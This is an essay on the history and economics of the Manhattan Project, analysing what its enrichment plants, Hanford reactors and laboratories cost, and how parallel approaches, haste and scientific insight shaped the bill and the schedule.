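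Cooling was one of several limits on the reactors. If the can around a uranium slug was faulty, water could reach the metal and make the slug swell and jam in its tube. Canning was among the plant's hardest early problems. At the first reactor, a neutron-absorbing gas also built up unexpectedly and delayed full power. Later the graphite began to expand under irradiation, and in March 1946 the operators shut down the oldest reactor to preserve its remaining working life.

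Hanford cost less than half as much as the three enrichment plants, even though DuPont's construction force there was larger than K-25's. It supplied the plutonium for two of the first three nuclear explosions. Hanford cost less because plutonium and uranium are different elements, so a few chemical steps could separate them, while K-25 needed thousands of stages to enrich uranium. Chemical separation worked even though plutonium made up well under a thousandth of the irradiated metal, which made it scarcer there than uranium-235 is in natural uranium. Plutonium extraction needed shielding and remote controls, but not the acres of barrier or thousand magnets used for enrichment.

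Extra design work at Los Alamos offset some of the saving from using plutonium, which would not work in the simple gun design and needed one that was harder to develop.

### Did Oak Ridge use a seventh of America's electricity?

No. It used about 1%.

At its peak in August 1945, Oak Ridge consumed 0.9% of the electricity generated in the United States. The physicist Cameron Reed's *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, which used wartime records, found that the site consumed about 200 million kilowatt-hours that month, an average of 269 megawatts. The whole country generated about 22,700 million kilowatt-hours in an average month. Kenneth Nichols, the officer in charge of the Manhattan District, gave a much higher share, one seventh, in his 1987 memoir. Gosling repeated that figure, and a sign at Oak Ridge, shown in the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge Wayside*, still quotes it.

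One seventh of national generation would have been about 4,400 megawatts. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which supplied Oak Ridge, had a capacity of 2,507 megawatts in August 1945, so the claim could not have been true even if all of the authority's power had gone to the project. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of this regional supply. Transmission lines at Oak Ridge could deliver up to 310 megawatts, about an eighth of the authority's capacity.

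The correct figure is still very large for one site. Y-12 accounted for 200 of the 310 megawatts, and it used 1.6 billion kilowatt-hours between November 1943 and the end of July 1945. That is about 100 times the energy the Hiroshima bomb released. Y-12 alone used about 31 million kilowatt-hours for each kilogram of uranium-235 in the bomb.

The error matters because hardly any other country could attempt a bomb programme that took a seventh of the electricity of the world's largest economy. A medium-sized industrial country could find 269 megawatts, though in wartime it would have to take that power from other uses.

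### What physics required and what the methods added

Some of this plant was unavoidable for anyone who chose these routes, however clever they were. A better solvent could not have separated the uranium isotopes in 1943, and no barrier can enrich uranium hexafluoride by more than 0.43% in one pass. A reactor has to shed about a megawatt-day of heat for every gram of plutonium it makes.

Enriching uranium requires little energy in principle. The thermodynamic minimum for separating a kilogram of uranium-235 at room temperature is about 60 kilojoules, enough to heat a cup of water for tea. Y-12 used nearly two billion times as much. No practical process comes near the minimum, but the gap shows that the plants needed so much electricity because of their methods, which used nearly all of it to pump gas or power magnets rather than to separate isotopes.

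The enrichment methods also differed greatly in the labor and equipment they needed. Y-12 needed about twice as many operators as K-25. The Army shut down most of Y-12 soon after the war, once K-25 could do the work, and the country no longer needed the silver, the racetracks and most of the jobs that Y-12's method had required. K-25's method, gaseous diffusion, was the only enrichment process the United States used during the Cold War. Smyth pointed out in 1945 that the gas centrifuge, which the project had dropped, had an advantage over diffusion because its gain depends on the difference between the two masses, not on the square root of their ratio.

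Even within one method, the amount of plant needed depended heavily on the quality of the equipment. The barrier in Columbia's first experiment would have needed about 5,100 stages to reach 90%, and a perfect barrier would have needed 2,400. Research on barriers could therefore have eliminated more than half of the stages, but it could not have reduced them to a few dozen.

The plant's size also depended on the rate of production. A diffusion plant needs more stages to enrich uranium further, and larger stages to produce more of it per day. At the kilogram a day planned in 1942, K-25 would have made the Hiroshima bomb's uranium-235 in about seven weeks. A plant with the same number of stages and a hundredth of the flow could have used far smaller pumps and far less barrier, but would have taken 14 years.

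## How much of the bill paid for speed and for not knowing what would work?

If the project's managers had known in 1942 what they knew by August 1945, they could have made atomic bombs for well under half of what they spent. Plutonium turned out to be much cheaper to make than enriched uranium, so they could have done without the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge. But nobody was sure plutonium would work, and the managers believed they were racing Germany, so they paid for several methods at once and started building before the scientists had finished their research.

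### Backing several methods at once

By May 1942 the scientists had five candidate methods for making bomb material. Three enriched uranium, by gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation or gas centrifuge, the last of which the project soon dropped. The other two made plutonium in reactors that slowed their neutrons with graphite or heavy water. Conant wrote to Bush that all five looked equally promising, but that unforeseen delays could make one of them six months or a year slower than another. He warned that dropping two or three at that stage might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". The management researcher Sylvain Lenfle (2011) used this letter in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* to explain why the project ran its methods side by side.

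This policy is usually called "parallel approaches", as in Lenfle's title. A project pursues two or more solutions to the same problem at once, although one success would be enough. The alternative is to back the most promising solution and try another only if it fails. That costs less, but each failure can take years to discover.

The case for parallel approaches is partly arithmetic. If each of *n* methods has the same chance *p* of working, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one works is

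1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each method independently has a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 30% with one method, 51% with two, 66% with three, 76% with four and 83% with five. Each extra method adds less than the one before. Economists at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force, concluded in the 1950s that pursuing more than three or four added little. Scherer (2007), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, found that more approaches are worth funding when the benefits are large and each approach is unlikely to succeed. The bomb met both conditions in 1942.

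The formula is too optimistic for the bomb, though, because the methods shared some of their risks. Every plant's size depended on how much material a bomb would need, so building more kinds of plant could not protect the project against an error in estimating that amount. On 5 October 1942 Groves asked the Chicago scientists how accurate their estimate of this amount was, expecting to hear 25% or 50%. They told him it was correct to within a factor of ten, and he later compared himself to a caterer who has to prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

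Groves's rule that autumn was to build both when one method was good and another promising, because time mattered more than money. The project applied this rule at almost every level. Plutonium was a backup for uranium-235, and electromagnetic separation and gaseous diffusion were competing ways to supply the uranium. Los Alamos gave priority to the gun design and kept a small group working on implosion. An even smaller group studied a fusion bomb, although Oppenheimer did not expect one during the war.

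Some of these alternatives cost very little. The Chicago laboratory studied twelve chemical processes for extracting plutonium, mostly through bench work. The economist Richard Nelson, who used the bomb as an example in 1959, recommended running many approaches at this early stage and cutting the list as estimates improved. Groves cut the list but still took two enrichment methods and a plutonium route to full-scale plants. Building the two enrichment plants, K-25 and Y-12, at the same time accounts for nearly $1 billion of the bill.

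### Heavy water, a cheap reserve

The heavy-water plants show that a reserve could cost little when the project could attach it to existing factories. According to the Manhattan District's history, the Canadian plant, at Trail in British Columbia, used hydrogen that a fertiliser works was already producing. Construction took ten months, from September 1942 to June 1943. The three American plants stood at Army ordnance works in West Virginia, Indiana and Alabama, where they could use spare steam and existing utilities. Together, the four plants were designed to make just under three tons of heavy water a month.

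The American plants made heavy water by distilling ordinary water, which works because heavy water boils at a slightly higher temperature. Dale Babcock, a DuPont chemist, had been an expert on a more specialised method, distilling liquid hydrogen. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Dale Babcock's Interview* (1986), he recalled recommending water instead because speed mattered most and manufacturers could supply the equipment off the shelf.

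Babcock remembered that the heavy-water plants made about thirty tons before they closed, and that it went to Canada for use in reactors. Some of the project's heavy water also went into CP-3, an experimental reactor described in *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactors. Hanford never needed any. The heavy-water plants were the largest item in the accounts that contributed nothing to the first bombs, and they cost only 1.4% of the total.

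The project spent very little of the money on methods that failed. Not knowing what would work was expensive because it led the project to build two complete routes to a bomb, both of which worked.

### Building on unfinished research

Groves wrote in his memoir that "always we assumed success long before there was any real basis for the assumption". By November 1942 the project had decided to go straight from research to full-scale production. Gosling describes how engineers froze the designs of three kinds of plant while research on them continued, knowing that later findings would force changes. The project skipped pilot plants, the small trial versions that manufacturers normally build first to find faults, which led to repeated shutdowns and constant troubleshooting. Y-12's first racetrack, for example, was stopped by short circuits of the kind a pilot plant is meant to reveal.

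Plutonium was a partial exception, because the X-10 reactor at Oak Ridge served as a trial plant. But X-10 was air-cooled, while Hanford's reactors were water-cooled and had nearly a hundred times the power. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History notes that there was no time to build another pilot plant closer to the final design. DuPont designed Hanford, developed its components and built X-10 at the same time, while the supporting science was still under way.

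X-10 was an imperfect trial, but it revealed the problem that ruled out the plutonium gun. In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium from X-10 and found that it fissioned spontaneously five times as often as earlier samples from a cyclotron. Los Alamos did not receive any plutonium from Hanford until 2 February 1945, so without X-10 it might have learned of the problem ten months later.

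Hanford also ended up with equipment it did not need because it was built in haste. DuPont built a plant that could make one reactor's cooling water as pure as distilled water, in case the reactor needed such pure water, but the operators never used the plant. They also left the equipment for removing dissolved gases from the water idle, since later research suggested that removing oxygen did more harm than good. DuPont built three plants for extracting plutonium, but engineers increased each plant's output, so two were enough and the third was kept in reserve.

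The accounts do not show how much the project's haste delayed other war programmes. The project's general priority rating was at first no higher than that of other war construction, because officials did not want to draw attention to the project. It reached AA-1 only in July 1944. But from September 1942, the Manhattan District could give the higher AAA rating to individual orders that would otherwise arrive late. According to the District's history of the priority system, the project also obtained hundreds of special directives from the War Production Board, the agency that controlled wartime industry. These kept the project's orders in place in a factory's schedule or moved them forward. When they moved forward, the orders they passed had to wait.

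By later standards this was very bad management. Lenfle and Loch, in *Lost Roots* (2010), contrasted it with the phased method that the US Defense Department made standard in the 1960s, in which managers define the goal at the start and approve each stage before the next begins. They argued that the Manhattan Project and other pioneering projects of the 1940s and 1950s succeeded by running trials in parallel and changing solutions as they learned. They added that experienced project managers react with distaste when they hear how the bomb project really worked (passage reprinted in Acquisition Talk, *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called "best practices" for management*, 2020).

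Their argument convincingly explains how the project met its deadline, but it is weaker as general advice because their main examples, the atomic bomb and the first ballistic missiles, are famous successes. To know how often this approach succeeds, one would also have to count the crash programmes that spent heavily and produced nothing. Nelson gave narrower advice, recommending parallel development when knowledge was poor and time was short, and more background research when time was not important.

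### Five hundred spare tubes

The first Hanford reactor nearly showed how badly a plant built on unfinished science could go wrong. It started up late on 26 September 1944. The operators raised its power to nine megawatts, and within hours the power began to fall. They pulled out the control rods, which absorb neutrons, to keep the reactor running, but by the following evening it had shut down completely. Some hours later it restarted by itself.

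Hanford's design produced few neutrons beyond those needed to keep the chain reaction going. Babcock put the surplus at about 2%, which had to cover everything in the reactor that absorbed neutrons without splitting. The physicist John Wheeler realised that the reactor was making such an absorber itself. Some fragments of split uranium become iodine-135, which decays over several hours into xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons extremely well. The xenon built up until it stopped the chain reaction. It then decayed, halving about every nine hours, and the reactor could start again.

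Wheeler had worried about something like this and had calculated that a fission product could cause serious trouble if it absorbed neutrons about three times as strongly as any substance then known. Xenon-135 turned out to absorb them about seventy times as strongly. Wheeler and Babcock had gone to Oak Ridge to look for signs of the effect in X-10, but the operators had not calibrated their instruments well enough to show it. Babcock did not press them because he needed their goodwill.

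The extra tubes DuPont had built into the reactor saved it. The physicists had calculated that it needed 1,500 tubes of uranium, but DuPont had built it with 2,004. Over the next four months the operators loaded more of the tubes, and the power the reactor could sustain rose steeply.

| Tubes loaded with uranium | Power reached (megawatts) |
|---|---|
| 1,003 | 17 |
| 1,300 | 60 |
| 1,500 | 90 |
| 2,004 | 250 |

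With 1,500 tubes, the reactor reached little more than a third of its intended power. Three such reactors would together have made about as much plutonium as the planners expected from one. Their output would have risen somewhat as neutrons destroyed other impurities in the graphite, but probably too slowly to produce two plutonium devices by August 1945.

Accounts differ on who deserves the credit. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Control Room* gives most of it to George Graves, a DuPont manager who insisted that the design have "stuff to spare". It also includes a former Hanford engineer's story that Crawford Greenewalt, DuPont's technical director, asked Groves directly for 500 more tubes. Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start up* credits Hood Worthington, also of DuPont, with ordering a one-third margin because chemical engineers normally did so. According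 to Gosling, some scientists had complained that DuPont was too cautious.

Babcock's interview is the most detailed account, though he gave it more than forty years later. He and Wheeler had pressed for the extra tubes, and he and Graves took the case to the manufacturing department. They argued that the design was losing neutrons to many small changes, such as holes for instruments and slightly thicker tubes, and that spare capacity would be a useful reserve. They did not predict the effect of xenon. The shielding blocks were almost ready to ship, and once they reached Hanford nobody could have drilled the extra holes. The manufacturer thought the change would take about a week.

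Wheeler, who pushed for the margin and then explained the failure, was a physicist, though the story is often told as one of practical engineers rescuing careless physicists. He thought something might go wrong but could not say what. More careful measurements at X-10 might have revealed the xenon in advance, but adding 500 extra tubes to each reactor was easier for the project than waiting for those measurements.

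### Turning rivals into a sequence

In the spring of 1944, neither Y-12 nor the unfinished K-25 looked likely to deliver enough enriched uranium in time. In June Oppenheimer suggested to Groves that the project make limited use of thermal diffusion, which led to the S-50 plant. Groves gave the contractor ninety days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant.

A production committee then had to work out how to connect three plants whose performance nobody could yet predict. At first S-50 and K-25 each sent their uranium to Y-12. In February 1945 the committee decided to send uranium through S-50, then K-25, then Y-12, and K-25's performance confirmed the choice in April. The plants could be joined easily because they all handled uranium and differed mainly in how enriched it was. Ord attributes the gain in efficiency to each method working best over a different range of enrichment.

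Lenfle thinks that combining the enrichment methods very probably saved the uranium bomb. Groves had already decided in 1943 that Y-12 would finish K-25's work, so Lenfle slightly oversimplifies when he describes the methods as competitors until mid-1944, when the managers realised that they could combine them. The new steps in 1944 and 1945 were adding S-50 and choosing the order of the plants from results rather than plans.

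The sequence was a good idea and cost almost nothing, but it came after the project had spent most of its money. If the planners had designed the sequence in 1942, they could probably have built a smaller Y-12, because many of its machines did early enrichment that K-25 later did better. But they would then have depended on K-25 when nobody could yet make its barrier.

### What a plutonium-only project would have cost

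If planners had known that graphite reactors and the plutonium bomb would both work, they could have left out the three enrichment plants, the Oak Ridge headquarters and utilities, and the heavy-water plants. They would still have needed Hanford, the laboratories, special materials and government overhead. On Brookings' figures, the bill would have been roughly $701 million, or 37% of the actual $1,890 million.

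| Spending to end of 1945 ($ million) | Actual project | Plutonium only |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, Clinton Laboratories, research and development | 170.7 | 170.7 |
| Hanford | 390.1 | 390.1 |
| Special materials and government overhead | 140.6 | 140.6 |
| Enrichment plants, Oak Ridge headquarters and utilities | 1,161.4 | 0 |
| Heavy-water plants | 26.8 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,889.6** | **701.4** |
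| **Laboratories' share** | **9%** | **24%** |

The laboratories' share rises to 24% only because the total is smaller. The share of spending that went to science therefore depends a great deal on how many plants the government chose to build.

The $701 million is approximate, because the two routes also shared some costs. Clinton Laboratories used Oak Ridge's roads, housing and power, but splitting the site's common costs in proportion to each installation's own cost would add only about $4 million to the plutonium bill. On the other hand, some of the research money went on enrichment, and a smaller project would have had less overhead. Removing half of the research and overhead costs lowers the figure to about $648 million, or 34% of the project's total. Most of the spending on uranium would have remained, since Ord estimates that the plutonium programme used about 500 tonnes of natural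 uranium, against about 10 tonnes for a uranium bomb.

Some of the benefits were also shared. In May 1944 Los Alamos started a small research reactor that ran on 565 grams of uranium-235, which a project without enrichment plants could not have supplied.

More importantly, nobody in 1942 could have made this choice responsibly. No reactor had yet run when Groves told DuPont to begin. After the plutonium gun failed in July 1944, some scientists doubted that implosion would work either. A manager forced to keep just one route that month would probably have kept uranium, because its bomb design was nearly certain. Leaving out the plutonium route (Hanford, Clinton Laboratories and heavy water) would have saved less than a quarter of the total and left the United States with only one bomb in August 1945.

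The second route was also cheap compared with the war. Ord's estimate that the whole project cost nine days of American war spending implies that the enrichment side cost about six. On financial grounds alone, the government could justify that expense if having a second route was likely to shorten the war by a week. The planners had to decide based on what they expected, and historians still disagree about how much the bombs shortened the war.

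Even without knowing how plutonium would turn out, a country that could wait a year or two for uranium bombs might have saved money by leaving out Y-12, since K-25 took over from it soon after the war. A uranium-only project without Y-12 would have cost about $970 million, roughly half the actual bill, plus the cost of extending K-25 to reach bomb-grade enrichment. The $478 million spent on Y-12 therefore largely paid for having a uranium bomb in 1945 rather than later.

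Perfect foresight could have saved about $1.2 billion, nearly all of it spent on industry. Hanford and the special materials would still have cost $493 million, almost three times as much as all the laboratories. A less hurried government could have cut this further by building one reactor instead of three and waiting about three times as long for each bomb. But it would still have needed the river pumps, the extraction plant and a town for the workers, so it would have saved much less than two thirds and still spent several hundred million dollars on industry.

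## Does a small share of the cost mean that science mattered little?

Science mattered more to the Manhattan Project than its share of the cost suggests. Los Alamos, Clinton Laboratories and the general research line together took 9% of the project's money, but the scientists' work helped decide which plants the government needed and whether anyone could make the plants' product explode. More or better thinking could therefore have made a significant difference. It would have changed little in a project whose designs were already settled.

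### If thinking had been free or instant

If the project had built the same plants but paid nothing for its scientists and laboratories, the government would have saved $171 million and still paid $1,719 million. Some research may be counted in the plant accounts, but even the most generous allowance for it raises science's share of the cost to about 16% and the saving to about $300 million.

There is a similar limit for time, but it depends on the critical path, the chain of tasks whose delay delays the whole project. If thinking takes up a fraction *f* of that chain, and people start to think *k* times as fast, the new duration is

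old duration × (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*)

Even if *k* were infinite, the 1 − *f* would remain, so faster thinking can shorten the project by at most *f*. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs when they speed up only one part of it.

For the Manhattan Project, the answer depends on the start date chosen. Just under 35 months passed between Groves's appointment in September 1942 and the bombing of Hiroshima. Roosevelt approved the full-scale plan on 28 December 1942, about three and a half months after the appointment. If everything before that date counts as thinking and everything after it as building, *f* is about 10%. Thinking ten times as fast would have saved about three months, and infinitely fast thinking only about ten days more.

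If we count from the discovery of fission in December 1938, thinking took up four of the six years and eight months, and *f* rises to about 60%. The civilian committees' $15 million, less than 1% of the eventual cost, funded the work for nearly all of those four years.

The 60% is too high, because much of the four years was spent persuading officials. Faster physicists would not have helped while the head of the Uranium Committee kept the British findings from his own scientists. The 10% is too low, because engineers were still solving problems during construction, and K-25 lacked a satisfactory barrier for much of that time. Thinking and building overlapped in the 31 months after Roosevelt's decision, and we can't tell from the dates alone how long the builders spent waiting for answers.

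### What the bombs waited for

The planners wanted the bomb designs ready by the time the plants had made enough material, according to the Manhattan District's history of Los Alamos. The designers of the uranium bomb finished early, freezing the design in February 1945. By the start of May the bomb was ready except for its uranium, according to *Little Boy*, a reference article on the weapon. At that point Nichols expected enough uranium-235 for one bomb before 1 August and for a second in December.

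The finished parts therefore waited about three months for uranium from Oak Ridge. In *Plan of Operations*, Groves (1945) predicted on 24 July that the bomb would be ready to leave the Pacific island of Tinian between 1 and 10 August, and it left on the 6th. Faster work by the designers would not have brought that date forward unless they had also found a way to use less uranium. The project had no uranium to spare for a test, but Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs* says the designers were sure the bomb would work.

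The date of the plutonium bomb is harder to explain. According to Gosling, the bomb's design was approved in March 1945 and plutonium began arriving in quantity in May. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, dated 23 April, Groves (1945) reported that "scientific difficulties" had ended his hope of having an implosion bomb in late spring. He wrote that these difficulties meant each bomb would need more material and give less explosive force for its weight. He expected to have enough plutonium for a test in early July, and the test took place on 16 July.

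So unfinished science caused part of the wait for plutonium. A better design would have needed less plutonium, which Hanford could have supplied sooner. Groves's dates suggest that the difficulties added a month or two to the wait.

After the test, the pace depended mostly on production. In April Groves had expected to be able to drop a plutonium bomb every ten days from late August. On 10 August Groves (1945) told the Army's Chief of Staff that the next bomb would be ready after 17 or 18 August instead of 24 August, because the project had gained four days in manufacture.

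The laboratory was more important than these dates might suggest. Los Alamos kept up with the plants partly because Groves and Conant sent it more people whenever it seemed likely to fall behind. With fewer scientists, it might not have had a working bomb design by the time the plutonium was ready.

### Cheap to hire and hard to find

Spending on scientists was small because there were few of them and their pay was low. Los Alamos paid its scientists either on a government scale based on their degrees and years since graduating, or roughly what they had earned before. It hired technicians at market rates, so they often earned more than the younger scientists. Until 1945, anyone earning more than $400 a month had almost no chance of a rise.

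The laboratory's payroll for staff on monthly salaries, including administrators, was about $50,000 in June 1943, $160,000 in June 1944 and $175,000 in June 1945. That suggests a total of about $3.3 million over the two years, or less than 0.2% of the whole project's cost.

Scientists were paid little, but the laboratory could not easily hire more of them. The Manhattan District's history refers to an "absolute scarcity" of trained scientists and technicians in wartime. Los Alamos doubled its working population about every nine months, and struggled most to find junior scientists and skilled technicians. Its recruiters couldn't visit universities because that would have breached security. The laboratory also had trouble keeping its young men out of the Army, since draft boards were not allowed to know what the work was for.

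In February 1944 the War Department ended all draft deferments for its contractors' employees under 22. Los Alamos had a small group of highly trained people that young, whom the Army drafted and sent back to the laboratory as soldiers. The Army also assigned other technically trained soldiers there, and by May 1945, 29% of the enlisted men in the laboratory's technical detachment had college degrees. The laboratory's payroll excludes their Army pay, which makes its scientific labour look even cheaper.

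Housing was another limit, because the planners had expected a small community of researchers. According to the District's history, the shortage of homes constantly made it harder to hire and keep staff. More money for salaries would not have solved this quickly, because building more houses used scarce labour and materials and further strained the site's water and power supplies.

An input's share of the cost is a fair guide to its usefulness only if the buyer can get as much of it as they want at the going price. Groves could not get as many scientists as he wanted. Ord treats them as a tightly limited resource, separate from money and less skilled labour. Radar and other war projects needed them too, and no country could train many more leading physicists in the six and a half years between the discovery of fission and the bomb. The United States had unusually many because of its large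 network of well-funded universities and because Hitler had driven many Jewish scientists out of Europe.

Nobody carefully counted the project's scientists. Ord cites an Atomic Heritage Foundation estimate that 6,000 to 10,000 took part nationwide, with a third to a half of them at Los Alamos. On that estimate, scientists made up between 1% and 2% of the half million people the project hired.

The upper end of the estimate looks doubtful. If half of 10,000 scientists worked at Los Alamos, there would have been 5,000 there, but Groves's April memorandum puts total employment at the site at about 6,100, and the two main machine shops alone employed 446 men at their peak. The estimate counts everyone who took part over the whole project, so it can exceed the number present at any one time. It may also count many engineers and technicians as scientists.

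*Demystifying Manhattan*, Martin's review of a book on the project's physics, credits historians with showing that engineers, chemists and metallurgists were much more essential than physicists. If so, physicists' salaries are a poor measure of how much the project depended on thinking, since many of the people solving its problems worked for the companies that built the plants.

Machinists were in short supply, as scientists were. In autumn 1944 Conant hired every civilian machinist he could find for Los Alamos, according to *Final Bomb Design*, a history of the laboratory's last year of work. By January 1945 a third of the 219 men recruited in November and December had left, and more than half of those who left gave living conditions as the reason. More physicists could not have replaced those machinists. Scarcity shows that scientists were worth more than their pay, but the same was true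 of some manual workers.

### No bomb without either

Oppenheimer told Congress that neither scientists nor industry alone could have made the bomb. If he was right, the project needed both, so comparing their costs can't show which mattered more.

Ord draws the same distinction in a diagram of the steps to a bomb. Some steps were all necessary, such as obtaining uranium-235 and designing a bomb to use it, while others were alternatives, such as the different methods of enrichment. A planner can sensibly use cost to choose between alternatives, but can't leave out a necessary step, whatever it costs. Ord's highest grade of difficulty covers both many years of scientific enquiry around the world and the largest industrial project ever undertaken.

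In July 1944, the wartime value of the Hanford plutonium plant, which cost five times as much as Los Alamos, depended on a scientific problem that nobody had solved. Tests had ruled out the gun design for reactor-made plutonium, so Hanford's product would be useless for the war unless Los Alamos could make implosion work.

Los Alamos had been organised around gun-type bombs, with implosion as a difficult but promising alternative. Oppenheimer now reorganised the whole laboratory and created two divisions for implosion. The physicist Robert Bacher led one, to study the process and design the bomb, and the chemist George Kistiakowsky led the other, to develop the explosives. Fermi arrived from Chicago in September to lead a third new division and oversee research and theory. Work on the uranium gun continued as before, since it had turned out to be fairly simple.

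The change freed some chemists and physicists, because the plutonium gun had needed extraordinarily pure metal and implosion did not. The new divisions took them on at once and still needed more people. Recruiters brought in scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge, and in November Oppenheimer began arranging for a rocket research group at the California Institute of Technology to take on some of the engineering. In March 1945 he set up the Cowpuncher Committee to oversee the implosion work. A month later the laboratory settled on one design and left the alternatives to the California group, because it had no time to pursue them.

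Much of this was what Ord calls grind, meaning steady progress through money and ordinary labour. The main machine shop, for example, worked 25,000 man-hours in December 1944. But Ord thinks implosion probably would not have been ready in time without Teller, Kistiakowsky and the mathematician John von Neumann. Nobody can test that judgment, but it fits his idea of insight as sudden progress by a few very talented people.

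Oppenheimer was reluctant to call even the laboratory's work science. Time's *Terribly More Terrible* reports that he told senators that what happened during the war was a "frantic and rather ruthless exploitation of the known". By that standard, science had an even smaller share of the budget than the accounts suggest. But the project still needed people who understood existing knowledge well enough to apply it, and could not have made a plutonium bomb without them.

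Ord adds that if the scientists had foreseen the problem with reactor-made plutonium much earlier, they might have thought implosion too difficult and given up on plutonium. Foreseeing it would have helped only if they had also known that implosion would work.

### Ideas that changed the plant

Some of the most valuable ideas changed what the government had to build. The limit on what free science could save leaves this out, because it assumes that the plants stay the same. In May 1940 the physicist Louis Turner worked out how a new element made from uranium-238, the common isotope, might be used in a bomb, and sent Szilard a paper on the idea. Turner saw this mainly as a way to get explosive power from uranium-238, but Szilard realized that chemists could separate the new element, later named plutonium, from uranium, so a bomb would not require isotope separation.

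That idea worked only because of an earlier one about reactors. An even mixture of uranium and graphite, the obvious design for a reactor, cannot sustain a chain reaction unless the uranium is enriched. In July 1939 Fermi and Szilard independently realised that an even mixture was a poor arrangement, and within days Szilard had thought of spacing lumps of uranium through the graphite, which made it possible to use natural uranium. Without this arrangement, making plutonium would have required an enrichment plant first, and the plutonium route would have lost most of its advantage.

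In Ord's terms, the plutonium route replaced a lot of grind with insight, because its material was comparatively cheap and its hardest problems were conceptual ones about implosion. He estimates that the uranium route cost about three times as much, although it produced fewer bombs. He also notes that the project finished the first bomb of each type within three days of the other, counting only the two bombs dropped on Japan. The plutonium route finished first if the device tested in July is included.

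A plutonium-only project would have cost about $1.2 billion less than the actual one, a saving seven times what all the laboratories cost. Ideas alone could not have secured that saving in 1942, but it is far larger than the 9% limit that science's share of the cost seems to imply.

Better bomb designs could also produce more bombs from the same amount of uranium or plutonium. According to Wellerstein, Oppenheimer suggested to Groves after the July 1945 test that Los Alamos could rework the uranium meant for the Hiroshima bomb into several implosion bombs. Groves refused because he wanted the first bomb delivered as soon as possible. Making even two bombs from that uranium would have raised output as much as building a second set of enrichment plants, and the existing set had cost about $1 billion.

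Redesigning a bomb took time, however, and could go wrong. A memorandum to the Army's leadership, *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945* (1945), describes a design change that would have produced slightly more bombs by mid-October. The change would have delayed production by ten days, and the project would have needed about a month to catch up. The writer decided against it because new designs always risked new difficulties.

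After the war ended, the project had less reason to hurry. Estimates made soon afterwards put future output at six Hiroshima-type uranium bombs a year, compared with ten to twelve plutonium bombs. The planners decided to stockpile the uranium-235 rather than use it in an already obsolete design.

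## Could a better idea have replaced the plants?

A better idea did replace the plants, but only after the war. The gas centrifuge, a spinning machine that enriches uranium gas, now does K-25's work with far less electricity and far fewer people. American officials knew about it in 1941 and at first preferred it to gaseous diffusion. They dropped it during the war, and captive engineers in the Soviet Union made it practical in the early 1950s.

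### The favourite of 1941

Physicists first suggested separating isotopes by centrifuge in 1919. Several tried and failed before Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia separated the isotopes of chlorine in 1934 (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008, *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*). In 1941 the government allotted nearly four times as much money to Beams's centrifuges as to gaseous diffusion, which nobody had tried on uranium (Wellerstein, 2012, *Zippe's Centrifuges*). An early wartime report described both methods as "definitely adequate" (published by the National Security Archive, a research group).

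The 1941 estimates for centrifuges were encouraging. In *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project*, Reed cites an estimate that 22,000 machines could make a kilogram of uranium-235 a day, at a cost of $44 million, or $2,000 a machine. In January 1942 the programme's planners asked Westinghouse, the electrical manufacturer, to develop a large production model and 24 smaller machines for a pilot plant.

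By that autumn, Beams's experimental machine had achieved only 60% of the separation that theory predicted. A plant making 100 grams a day might therefore need 25,000 machines, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office. That is 250 machines for each gram of daily output, compared with 22 in the 1941 estimate. The machine's poor performance explains less than a factor of two of the increase, so the two estimates must have differed in other assumptions too.

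Westinghouse's full-scale model also vibrated badly, and its parts kept failing. Gosling reports that on 12 November 1942 the Military Policy Committee, which supervised Groves, cancelled the centrifuge on the advice of Groves and Conant. It kept gaseous diffusion, although nobody could yet make a satisfactory barrier for it. The committee was guessing which method's problems engineers would solve first.

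Some histories date the end of the centrifuge project to 1944, because research continued for another year after the committee ruled out a production plant. Reed found in Army records that by early 1944 engineers had run a full-scale prototype at close to production speed, and smaller units had enriched uranium almost as well as theory predicted. But the machines could not run for long without breaking down.

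Wellerstein sees a gap in the project's policy of trying everything. The project usually gave each method to a single laboratory under one eminent scientist. If Beams's group chose a poor approach, there was no rival group to try a better one. A second centrifuge laboratory would have cost little by the project's standards, though it would have needed scarce scientists and engineers.

### What the captive engineers changed

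After the war the Soviet government set captured German and Austrian specialists to work on centrifuges. The physicist Max Steenbeck led the work, and Gernot Zippe, an Austrian, did much of it. It went slowly at first. A prisoner who had been at their institute in the late 1940s told American intelligence that he had seen little progress, and that one of the Germans doubted the centrifuge would ever work on an industrial scale (National Security Archive, 2012). Within a few years the group had a machine that was far simpler than any in the West and ran without crashing.

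R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, argued in *The End of Manhattan* (2012) that this success required no new science or special materials. The group had changed a few mechanical details, using solutions that engineers had mostly worked out around 1900. In a passage that Wellerstein quotes, Kemp blamed the wartime failure on "a preliminary design that was never developed to its fullest possible extent". On this view, American industry could have built a working centrifuge in 1942 if it had been given the right drawings.

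Four years earlier, Kemp and two co-authors had attributed the failure to high-speed bearings, which nobody had yet perfected. The two explanations are compatible, because engineers can know a principle for forty years before anyone applies it successfully to a particular machine.

The American centrifuge work that followed Zippe's release supports Kemp's argument. The Soviet Union released Zippe in 1956, and two years later the Atomic Energy Commission hired him to rebuild the machine at the University of Virginia, where Beams had worked. Union Carbide, which ran K-25, then gave the problem to a team of no more than 15 people. Within 15 months they had learned to make every component and had run a set of linked centrifuges at 80% efficiency, according to the National Security Archive's summary of Kemp's research. That took fewer than 20 person-years of work, compared with about 220,000 for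 the Manhattan Project. However, the team started from a proven design and was testing the technology, not making uranium for bombs.

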